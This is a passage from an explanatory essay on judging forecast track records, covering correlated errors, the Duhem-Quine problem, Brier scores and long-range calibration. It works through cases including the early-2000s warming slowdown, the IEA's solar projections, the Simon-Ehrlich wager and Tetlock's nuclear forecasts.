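*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the effective number of regions from the variance of the average and traces the idea to the "design effect" that Kish introduced in 1965. For the ten regions, the effective number is 1.2, so the likelihood ratio is 2.3 to the power 1.2, or about 2.7 to 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8 the limit is 1.25, so adding more regions would barely change the likelihood ratio.

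Correlations this high occur in practice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to three AI models from different companies and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of the models may have been trained on the answers to some questions, but the correlation was about the same when Spiro removed the suspicious ones. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the usual correlation for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3, and at 0.2 three people would count as a little over two. Among US forecasting models for COVID-19 cases, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found a cluster of 14 with an average correlation of 0.86. Combining the forecasts improved accuracy by 34%, compared with the 97% that would have been possible if the errors had been independent and unbiased.

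These studies concern many forecasters answering the same questions, while a long-horizon forecast usually comes from one model with many interim predictions. The same arithmetic applies, and the correlations may well be higher because a single model uses the same assumptions throughout. The arithmetic also applies to hits, so ten correct predictions in a boom year should not be counted as ten independent successes.

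People often find a run of misses on the same side more persuasive than the size of the misses. If a sound model's errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of ten shortfalls in a row would be 1 in 1,024. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the chance would be about 23%. One-sided misses therefore count against the model only if they don't all come from the same shock. Shortfalls in different years, with different causes, would be much harder to dismiss than the same number in one recession.

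If a shock has a lasting effect, one bad year leaves every later reading below the forecast trend, even though the forecast got only one yearly change wrong. Comparing yearly changes as well as levels distinguishes this record from one in which growth was slower than forecast every year.

Defenders can overuse the argument. A high correlation among the misses doesn't show that they were bad luck, because a wrong drift also produces misses in the same direction. The *r* in the formula has to be the correlation that errors would have if the model were right. A forecaster can estimate it from earlier periods, or argue for it from known common causes such as a recession. Calculating it from the disputed misses would discount the pattern that a wrong model produces.

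### Inputs, relation and measurement

Many models predict an outcome from inputs. The fast model might rest on a claim that the index gains 1.5 doublings for every doubling of investment, and an assumption that investment will quadruple in the first year. Investment would then double twice and the index three times. If the index gains only 1.71 doublings, the fault could be in any of three places.

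- The inputs may have been wrong. If investment only slightly more than doubled, rising by a factor of 2.2, the claimed relation implies an index of 3.3, which is what happened.
- The relation may have been wrong. If investment did quadruple and the index still reached only 3.3, each doubling of investment bought 0.86 doublings of the index instead of 1.5.
- The measurement may have been faulty. The true value could have been 8 on a test with too few hard questions to register anything above 3.3.

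A forecaster can separate the first two by rerunning the model with the inputs that actually occurred. Climate scientists have to do this because their models take future emissions as given. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that an old model with correct physics would still have projected the wrong warming if it assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, therefore compared projected and observed temperature changes both over time and relative to the change in external forcing (outside influences on the climate, such as carbon dioxide, that drive the warming). A projection that assumed the wrong forcing can fail the first comparison and still pass the second.

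Economic forecasters make the same distinction. The European Central Bank (ECB 2024) explains that its staff's inflation forecasts are conditional on assumptions about commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, among other things. In 2022, the ECB found that errors in these assumptions, particularly about energy prices, explained on average about three-quarters of its staff's recent inflation errors. The misses were therefore mostly poor evidence about the bank's account of how energy prices affect inflation, although the forecasts were still wrong for anyone who had used them to plan a budget.

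How much a wrong input excuses a miss depends on what the forecaster claimed. If the claim was "an index of 8 if investment quadruples" and investment grew less than that, the claim is untested. If it was "an index of 8 by the end of the year", the forecaster was also predicting investment and got it wrong. Forecasting a date of 2035 requires assuming how investment will change until then, and a shortfall in the first year is some evidence about the later years too.

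Inputs may also depend on the outcome. If investors cut spending because early results disappointed them, investment is low partly because the relation is weaker than claimed, and the rerun will make the model look better than it is. Two errors can also cancel, so checking the inputs is as useful after a hit as after a miss. If investment rose eightfold but each doubling produced only one doubling of the index, the index would reach 8 as forecast even though both parts of the model were wrong.

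Measurement error is the easiest excuse for a missed trend and often the easiest to test, since someone can measure again with a different instrument. If a harder test gives the same result, the excuse fails. If the new result matches the forecast, the miss disappears, but any earlier hits that depended on readings near the old test's limit also lose their value as evidence.

### No model faces the data alone

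The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, he wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed." W. V. Quine later extended the point to all beliefs about the world, and it is known as the Duhem-Quine problem. For a trend forecast, the hypothesis might be the relation between investment and output, and the auxiliary assumptions would include the investment path, the quality of the data and the noise model.

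Taken to its limit, this argument would let a forecaster explain away any record of misses. But it would be wrong to forbid such defences, because some have been correct. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) describes two from astronomy, one correct and one mistaken. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and calculated in 1845 that an unseen planet was responsible. Astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, eventually explained the discrepancy.

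Both defences looked reasonable when Le Verrier made them, but telescopes confirmed only one. This suggests that an excuse should have consequences of its own that someone can check. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that auxiliary hypotheses can build up their own record of passing tests. A forecaster who blames low investment should be able to point to accounts that show it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos went further, arguing that a theory which changes after a failure should also make new predictions, and that some of these should come true.

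A second limit comes from how confident the forecaster was in each assumption beforehand. Gershman uses a formula by Michael Strevens for a simple case, in which the outcome would have been impossible if the hypothesis and the auxiliary were both true, and certain otherwise. If *h* is the prior probability of the hypothesis and *a* is the probability of the auxiliary given the hypothesis, the probability of the hypothesis after the miss is

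*h* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *ah*)

Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the relation and, independently, 50% sure that investment would quadruple. After the miss, confidence in the relation should fall only to 82%, while confidence that investment quadrupled should fall to 9%. If the forecaster had been 90% sure of each, both should fall to 47%. It is therefore rational to blame a weak assumption before a strong one, but a forecaster who was sure of every assumption has no weak one to blame. This calculation is lenient toward the relation because it assumes the miss was certain if investment did not quadruple, and few real excuses would have made a miss certain.

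This works only if forecasters report their probabilities honestly. A forecaster who was publicly certain about investment can say after the miss that it was always a guess. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, makes a related objection to the Bayesian approach, that other people have no reason to accept how it divides the blame if the prior probabilities are only personal degrees of belief.

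Sober's alternative uses only likelihoods. A patient takes one of two tuberculosis tests, without knowing which, and the result is positive. The first test gives a positive result for 997 in 1,000 people with the disease and 2 in 1,000 without it. For the second test, the figures are 990 and 5. The result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if it came from the first test and about 200 to 1 if it came from the second, but it is almost no evidence about which test the patient took. One observation can be strong evidence about a hypothesis and almost none about an auxiliary assumption, so a missed prediction doesn't have to count equally against both.

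The two-year reading of the index also favours the slow model under either assumption about noise, by 27 to 1 if the noise is constant and by 5 to 1 if shocks accumulate. A defender of the fast model therefore gains little by insisting that shocks accumulate. The excuse that investment fell short is different, because the direction of the evidence depends on whether it is true. If investment did fall short, the result fits the fast model's relation perfectly, but if investment quadrupled, the result counts against that relation. People should therefore establish what happened to investment before arguing over the model.

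### A hit has to count too

Yudkowsky, in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, draws attention to a simple consequence of probability theory. A person's present confidence in a model must equal the average of the confidence they would have after a hit and after a miss, weighted by how likely they think each is:

P(model) = P(model | hit) × P(hit) + P(model | miss) × P(miss)

If a miss would lower someone's confidence in a model, a hit must raise it, because their current confidence should equal the average of their confidence after each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Suppose they are 70% confident in the model, expect a hit with 80% probability, and would drop to 50% after a miss. The miss contributes 0.2 times 50%, or 10 points, to the average, so the hit has to contribute the other 60. Dividing 60 by 0.8 gives 75% confidence after a hit. A hit should therefore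 raise their confidence by 5 points and a miss should lower it by 20, which balances because they expect hits to be four times as common.

Both sides in arguments about forecasts break this rule. A critic who treats a shortfall as a refutation but a success as luck can only lose confidence in the model, while a defender who treats every shortfall as noise and every success as confirmation can only gain it. Yudkowsky's example comes from the priest Friedrich Spee, who described in 1631 how witch-hunters took an accused woman's fear as proof of guilt and her lack of fear as proof too.

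The rule allows hits and misses to carry different weights, and a hit that every rival also predicted counts for nothing. In the invented index, a first-year reading of 8 would have favoured the fast model by 2.3 to 1, as much as the reading of 3.3 favoured the slow one. Growth alone, which both models predicted, would have favoured neither. No one should expect new data to lower their confidence on average. A reader who thinks the coming year's data will probably weaken the case for a 2035 date, with no offsetting chance of strengthening it, should lower their confidence now.

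## Three past cases: global warming, solar power and commodity prices

In a few cases, enough time has passed to see what early misses meant. After 1998 the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than climate models had projected, but then it warmed fast. Solar power outgrew the International Energy Agency's projections year after year. In 1980 a biologist bet that metal prices would rise over the next ten years and lost, though he would have won the same bet in many other decades.

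### The warming slowdown

For 1998 to 2012, climate models simulated an average warming of about 0.21°C per decade, while a leading temperature record of the time showed about 0.05°C. Newspapers and blogs were announcing well before 2012 that warming had stopped.

In *Is the climate warming or cooling?*, Easterling and Wehner (2009) examined how often a warming climate should have a flat decade. They fitted a trend to every ten-year period in simulations where greenhouse gases increase throughout the 21st century. Across the whole century, about 5% of these periods showed cooling. In the first half, when the simulated warming was slower, about 10% did, and only 26% showed statistically significant warming. One simulation warmed by about 4°C over the century but cooled very slightly from 2016 to 2031.

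The observed record contained flat stretches too. Temperatures showed no trend from 1977 to 1985 or from 1981 to 1989, although the climate warmed substantially between 1975 and 2008. The most recent flat stretch depended on its starting year. A strong El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, had made the world unusually hot in 1998. There was no real trend from 1998 to 2008, but there was significant warming from 1999 to 2008.

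In *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011) worked out how long a record has to be before warming stands out from chance variation. They divided the average trend in satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere from 1979 to 2010 by the typical size of the trends that arise by chance in simulations with no outside influence on the climate. This ratio was about 1 over ten years and above 3.9 over 32 years, mainly because chance trends were less than a quarter as large over the longer period. They concluded that identifying human influence takes at least 17 years of data.

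If the noise is normally distributed, these ratios can be converted into the likelihood ratios of the previous section. A ratio of 1 means the data are only 1.6 times as likely under warming at the observed rate as under no warming, while a ratio of 3.9 means they are about 2,000 times as likely. The full 32-year record, including the slow years, was therefore strong evidence that the atmosphere was warming.

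Seventeen years is the minimum for telling warming from no warming, and telling one rate of warming from another takes longer. Across the periods that Santer and colleagues examined, simulated warming was on average 35% to 55% faster than warming in the satellite data, depending on the dataset. Yet the observed trends never fell in the lowest 5% of simulated trends. A set of models that warmed more than a third too fast could therefore pass this test even with three decades of data.

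A group of Canadian researchers argued that the models did run too hot. According to a summary of their 2013 paper by PCIC, the climate institute that one of them directed, observed warming was significantly below the simulations for both 1998 to 2012 and 1993 to 2012. The longer period avoids starting in the hot year of 1998. However, the same models matched the rate of warming since 1900. Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers (2014) judged chance variation an unlikely explanation in a talk on the same work, *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*. They listed several other explanations, including wrong assumptions about volcanic particles and sunlight, and models that respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. They said that deciding between these would take careful comparison and more years of data.

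In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also reported that 111 of 114 climate model simulations showed more warming than was observed from 1998 to 2012. If someone had picked those years in advance, this would have been fairly strong evidence against the models.

However, people had picked the period because it looked slow. *The 'pause' in global warming in historical context* (Lewandowsky, 2018) measured how much this matters by simulating records in which temperature followed the models' average plus ordinary variability. It then applied a standard test to the slowest 15 years of each record, as if someone had chosen them beforehand. Nearly half failed, when only 5% should have. In 50 published papers that compared models with observations during the slowdown, 54% of the trends examined were the lowest of their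 length since modern warming began.

After allowing for this selection, Lewandowsky found no significant gap at any time between 2007 and 2016, even using only the data available in each year. Without that allowance, a significant gap appeared from about 2011 to 2013, and 31 of the 50 papers covered periods ending in those years. The test may be slightly lenient, because it estimates natural variability from past differences between the models and the observations, which would include any errors in the models.

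Researchers also found mistakes in the observations and the simulations. One widely used temperature record left out much of the Arctic, which warms especially fast, and a gradual switch from ships to buoys had made recent sea temperatures look too cool. When a new version of that record came out in 2012, its trend since 1998 changed from slightly negative to positive. The simulations had assumed a stronger sun and fewer volcanic particles than there were. Many comparisons also matched simulated air temperatures over the oceans with observed water temperatures. This mismatch accounted for about a quarter of the gap between simulations and observations from 2009 to 2013.

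Most of these corrections brought the models closer to the observations, so a sceptic could object that researchers found them because they were looking for reasons to close the gap. But other researchers could check the corrections. Two groups filled in the missing Arctic temperatures by different methods and got nearly the same result, which also agreed with independent reconstructions of the weather. Researchers agree less about the effect of particles from human pollution, which only one of the two main corrections to the simulations included.

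Part of the controversy was about definitions. Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016), in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, argued against claims to the contrary that observations did support a slowdown. This is compatible with Lewandowsky's result, since warming can slow for a while and still stay within the models' range. Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'*, traced the contradictory conclusions to different definitions and datasets. They reconciled models and data by accounting for natural variability, ocean heat uptake, changes in outside influences on the climate, and gaps in the observations.

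Later temperatures showed that warming had not stopped. Eyring, Gillett and colleagues called the slowdown temporary in *Human Influence on the Climate System*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, and reported that 2016 to 2020 was the warmest five-year period since at least 1850. Improved datasets also showed more warming from 1998 to 2012 than earlier ones had, and every estimate fell within the middle 80% of the newer simulations. Gillett, one of the chapter's two lead coordinators, had co-written the 2013 paper that found that the models had simulated too much warming.

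That paper was partly right. Eyring and colleagues have medium confidence that most models overestimate warming high in the tropical atmosphere, by at least 0.1°C per decade between 1979 and 2014. Santer (2017) attributes the models' excess warming of the atmosphere in the early 21st century only partly to faulty inputs. But the years of slow warming were a poor guide to long-run warming. A few simulations happened to reproduce the slowdown, and Lewandowsky notes that they projected the same warming for the end of the century as the rest.

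Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 older projections of global warming, published between 1970 and 2001, against temperatures up to 2017. Ten matched the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. When they compared warming relative to the change in greenhouse gases and other human influences, 14 matched. The best-known failure is the middle scenario that the climate scientist James Hansen published in 1988, which had about 54% too much warming. The human influences in that scenario grew 27% faster than the real ones. If warming is proportional to these influences, correcting for their faster growth leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

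One model from 1970 matched the observed temperatures by luck. Like several others from that decade, it responded too strongly because it ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, but it also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Its projection no longer matched once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for its inputs.

After record heat in 2023, researchers asked whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records for a change of slope and found none since the 1970s in most of them. They calculated that the rate would have to rise by at least 55%, to roughly 0.3°C per decade, for the change to be detectable. Foster and Rahmstorf (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, first subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño,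 volcanoes and the sun. They found that temperatures had risen significantly faster since 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945. The two results are compatible, because removing known sources of noise makes a smaller change detectable. The second result depends on those effects being estimated correctly, and a few very hot years at the end of a record can mislead, as a hot year at the start did.

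### The solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2010 edition projected that the world would reach about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, over eleven times the projection.

The IEA started each new edition's projection from the latest actual capacity, so one early surprise doesn't explain its record on solar. Each restart removed the earlier error, but the new projection fell short again. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew a widely shared chart of this pattern. In it, actual yearly installations curve steeply upward, while each projection branches off as a nearly flat line.

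A forecast that yearly solar installations will stay flat implies that the boom in capacity is about to end. Solar capacity worldwide grew by about 40% a year, from about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010 to about 300 at the end of 2016. The world installed roughly 75 gigawatts in 2016. If installations had stayed at that level, capacity would have grown by 25% in the first year, 20% in the second and only 11% in the sixth. It would have reached 750 gigawatts at the end of 2022, when the actual figure was already above 1,000.

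The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. For most of this period, its main scenario projected the effects of policies that governments had already adopted or announced. Governments then did more; China, for instance, repeatedly raised its solar targets. A minister deciding whether to introduce a subsidy needs to know what would happen without it, which a scenario that includes the subsidy can't show. If the policy assumptions were wrong, the miss was partly an input error.

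Energy modellers misjudged costs as well as policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by about 15% a year. These projections came from large models of energy and the economy, not from the IEA's scenarios, but they show how widespread the underestimate was. Falling costs also made it cheaper for governments to support solar power, so policy wasn't independent of the technology.

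The IEA also publishes a five-year outlook for renewable energy, which it does call a forecast, and it has repeatedly had to raise that too. In 2022 it raised expected growth by almost 30% from the year before, its largest upward revision until then. The reply is a reasonable account of what the main scenario was for, but it doesn't make the scenario a good guide to how much solar power the world would build, which is how many readers used it.

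### The Simon-Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would cause mass famine, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. By 1990 the world had about 800 million more people, all five metals were cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

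*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of them. Many people had taken the result of the original bet as settling whether population growth makes resources scarce.

Those results don't prove Ehrlich right either. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years, so a century contains only about ten separate bets. If each bet were a coin toss, Ehrlich's share of wins would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so winning 60% would not be unusual.

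The original bet was also weak evidence about the two men's views. Suppose that Ehrlich's view implied a rise of 2% a year in the real price of the five metals together, that Simon's implied a fall of 1%, and that yearly shocks of about 15% accumulate, as in a random walk. Over ten years the two predictions differ by 0.3 in natural logarithms, while the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks is 0.47. A fall of a little over a third, roughly what happened, favours Simon's view by only about 2 to 1. Using five metals helped less than it would have if their prices moved independently, because recessions reduce demand for all of them at once.

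The winner also depends on how one measures a price. *Luck or Insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) prices the metals in hours of work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars, and by that measure Simon would have won most of the ten-year periods. This measure favours Simon because wages have usually risen faster than prices, though it arguably comes closer to what a metal costs people. Ehrlich thought metal prices were a poor measure of environmental damage. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature. Simon declined because the trends did not measure human welfare directly.

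### What people could have known at the time

By the early 2010s, anyone who compared a few editions of the *World Energy Outlook* could see that each had projected yearly solar installations too low. A simple forecast that growth would continue at a gradually falling rate would have done much better. The scenarios also had no stated error range, so a defender could not cite one to argue that misses of this size were normal.

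The fifty papers on the warming slowdown contained far less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they covered overlapping parts of a single episode. By 2009 Easterling and Wehner had published an estimate of how often such slowdowns should occur. People could also check the rival claim that warming had stopped against the heat content of the oceans, which Eyring and colleagues report kept rising throughout. A careful reader in 2013 could have been confident that the world was still warming.

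The same reader could not have known whether the models ran somewhat too hot, because the most important corrections to the simulations came out in 2014 and 2015, and the temperatures that ended the slowdown came later. Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers were right that it would take more data to decide. Someone who dismissed the gap as pure noise in 2013 would have been right about the long-run trend, but would have had no reason to look for the errors in the inputs and measurements that explained much of the gap.

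Both sides of the wager could have known in 1980 that ten years was too short. Metal prices since 1900 had swung so widely from decade to decade that either side could win, regardless of who was right about scarcity.

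## Measuring calibration and skill at different forecast horizons

One lost bet is weak evidence about a forecaster, but a record of many forecasts can be much better evidence if each came with a probability. A judge can then check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The judge can also check skill, which is accuracy beyond that of a simple baseline such as "nothing will change". A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without having any skill.

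### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe.

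The average splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

To find the calibration error, we group the forecasts by stated probability and compare each group's probability with the share of its events that happened. The error is the average squared gap, weighted by group size. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, the share of all events that happened, so it depends only on the questions. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, so it is large when the forecaster has separated the events that happen from those that don't.

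A skill score compares the result with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse.

Suppose ten out of a hundred countries have a coup over some period, so the baseline is the base rate of 10%. One forecaster gave every country a 10% chance. A second gave 40% to 20 countries, eight of which had coups, and 2.5% to the other 80, two of which did. A third gave the same 20 countries 90% and the rest zero.

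| Forecasts | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every country | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 40% or 2.5% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 25% |
| 90% or 0% | 0.0505 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.118 | −31% |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no skill, so these forecasts wouldn't help someone decide which embassies to protect. The third forecaster knows as much as the second about where coups are likely, but is so overconfident that the score is worse than the first forecaster's. A reader who had seen enough of the third forecaster's record could correct for this by treating 90% as 40%, but no such correction could make the first forecaster's predictions useful.

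Measured skill also depends on the choice of baseline. Nobody knew beforehand that the base rate would be 10%, so the forecasts can also be compared with a baseline of "no coups anywhere". That baseline scores 0.10, which gives the first forecaster a skill of 10%.

The Brier score also penalizes confident mistakes fairly lightly. The third forecaster called coups impossible in two countries that had them, which added only 0.02 to the average. The same forecaster's logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be infinite. The logarithmic score suits rare disasters better, since ruling one out is a much worse mistake than the Brier score suggests.

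### Hits and misses without probabilities

Many published track records consist only of hits and misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. They never edit the original wording and publish a reason for every verdict, which is more than most forecasters do.

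The predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can work out the authors' calibration. They were fully right 48% of the time, which would show excellent calibration if they had thought each prediction about 50% likely, but serious overconfidence if they had thought each one 80% likely.

The hit rate doesn't establish skill either. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is reasonable, and a 48% hit rate would be impressive if such events typically had a 20% chance. But the scorecard has no outside estimate, made at the time, of how likely each event was. The hit rate also depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the hit rate for that year is 20% if partial hits count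 as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

Sometimes a reader can reconstruct the missing probabilities. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) looked for clues to how confident the two had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. For a second list of "less likely" innovations, they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds of up to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. The innovations on the first list should therefore have had probabilities above 83%.

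On this reading they were very overconfident. Giving all 100 innovations a 90% chance would have scored 0.45 on the Brier scale, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which they meant something like 65% to 90%, but even then they were overconfident.

### Why long forecast horizons are hard to score

Suppose someone issues a ten-year forecast every January for 30 years. By the end, 21 of the forecasts have come due, but their periods overlap, as in the reruns of the Simon-Ehrlich wager, so they amount to only about three independent tests, one for each decade. One-year forecasts over the same period would give about 30 independent tests.

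Three forecasts can't establish much about calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance in each of three decades will see all three happen 51% of the time. If the true chance was only 50%, all three would still happen 12.5% of the time. A perfect record over 30 years therefore favours good calibration over serious overconfidence by only about 4 to 1. With 30 independent one-year forecasts at 80%, 24 hits would favour good calibration by more than 300 to 1.

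Asking many questions at once adds less evidence if their errors are correlated. By the formula given earlier, 40 questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as about four and a half independent questions.

Many old forecasts are hard to grade because their wording is vague, as with the "reliable" weather forecasts mentioned earlier. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check for lack of data. Muehlhauser's 2019 review of long-range forecasting cites a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

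Few of these exercises included a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or an extrapolation of the existing trend, to show how hard the questions were. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a more recent contest on catastrophic risks, does allow comparison with simple baselines. In many of the earlier exercises, nobody seems to have planned to check the results, so the forecasters may have had little reason to be accurate.

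Comparing scores across forecast horizons is also risky because people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose a forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.20 on 100 one-year questions, half of which turn out yes. The same forecaster says 5% to each of 100 ten-year questions about rare events, and 5% of them happen, which gives a score of 0.0475. The ten-year score looks about four times better, although the forecaster's skill relative to always forecasting the base rate is 20% at one year and zero at ten.

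Pooling the questions makes this worse. The average score is 0.124, and a baseline that uses the overall base rate of 27.5% for every question scores 0.199. The pooled skill is therefore 38%, higher than at either forecast horizon, because the forecaster gets credit for knowing that the rare events were rare, which anyone would have known.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) divides Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The overall figure of 45% is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of either their computer and communication forecasts or the rest.

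### What the long-range records show

Muehlhauser found no study that avoided all these problems, and concluded that we can learn little from past exercises about how feasible long-range forecasting is. Some of the best short-range data come from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Most of its forecasts were made only one to six months ahead, but some questions stayed open for over a year.

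Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished final-year report. It shows a measure of discrimination called AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 matches guessing, and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than guessing. Superforecasters, the project's best performers, did much better than guessing and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

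The evidence for that is thin, because only questions that stayed open for a year can contribute to the 375-day result. Many forecasting questions also cover less unknown time as their deadlines approach. "Will there be a coup this year?" covers twelve unknown months in January but only one by December, so forecasters would become more accurate even if they were no better at predicting the next month than the next year.

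*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), mentioned earlier, is the main study for technology. Its success rate fell from nearly 40% at short forecast horizons to 14% beyond ten years. It allowed a timing error of up to 30% of the horizon, which is under four months for a one-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year one. If timing errors had grown only in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would have stayed level.

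Fye and colleagues tested nine forecast attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Predicted events were as likely to happen early as late. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, as in Albright's results, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data.

They also concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than a random guess, and Tarsney (2023) quotes this finding in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. The finding deserves little weight, because a random guess has an obvious meaning when a question has two or three fixed answers, but not when the answer could be any year or never. Muehlhauser also finds the study's random model unconvincing.

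*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the most careful test of forecasts beyond ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. Some forecasters were subject specialists and the others were well-educated generalists. By 2022 all the forecasts could be scored.

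The table gives their Brier scores beside a baseline that always predicts the base rate. The baseline has an unfair advantage because nobody knew the base rate in advance.

| Questions | Years ahead | Share that happened | Baseline | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
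| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists' raw scores got worse at longer horizons, but their skill did not fall steadily. At five years almost nothing had happened, so they had little chance to show skill. Their skill was about two-thirds at ten years and about half at 25, while the generalists' fell from about a third to about a fifth. On borders, both groups had a skill of about a third at five and ten years but only about an eighth at 25.

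Specialists and generalists were almost equally well calibrated across all the nuclear questions, with calibration errors of 0.002 and 0.003. But the specialists' resolution was 0.046, twice the generalists' 0.023, because they were better at telling which countries were likely to get the bomb. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that specialists gave average 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75% for the three countries that did, India, Pakistan and North Korea, while generalists gave 51% to 54%. The specialists' AUC fell from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years, and the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

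This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. However, only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and their success depends on three countries, two of which tested weapons in the same year. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they say that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Sweden, for example, was easy to rule out. The specialists also thought Iran slightly more likely than not to go nuclear within 25 years, and it didn't. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had set off an arms race in the Middle East, the specialists' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

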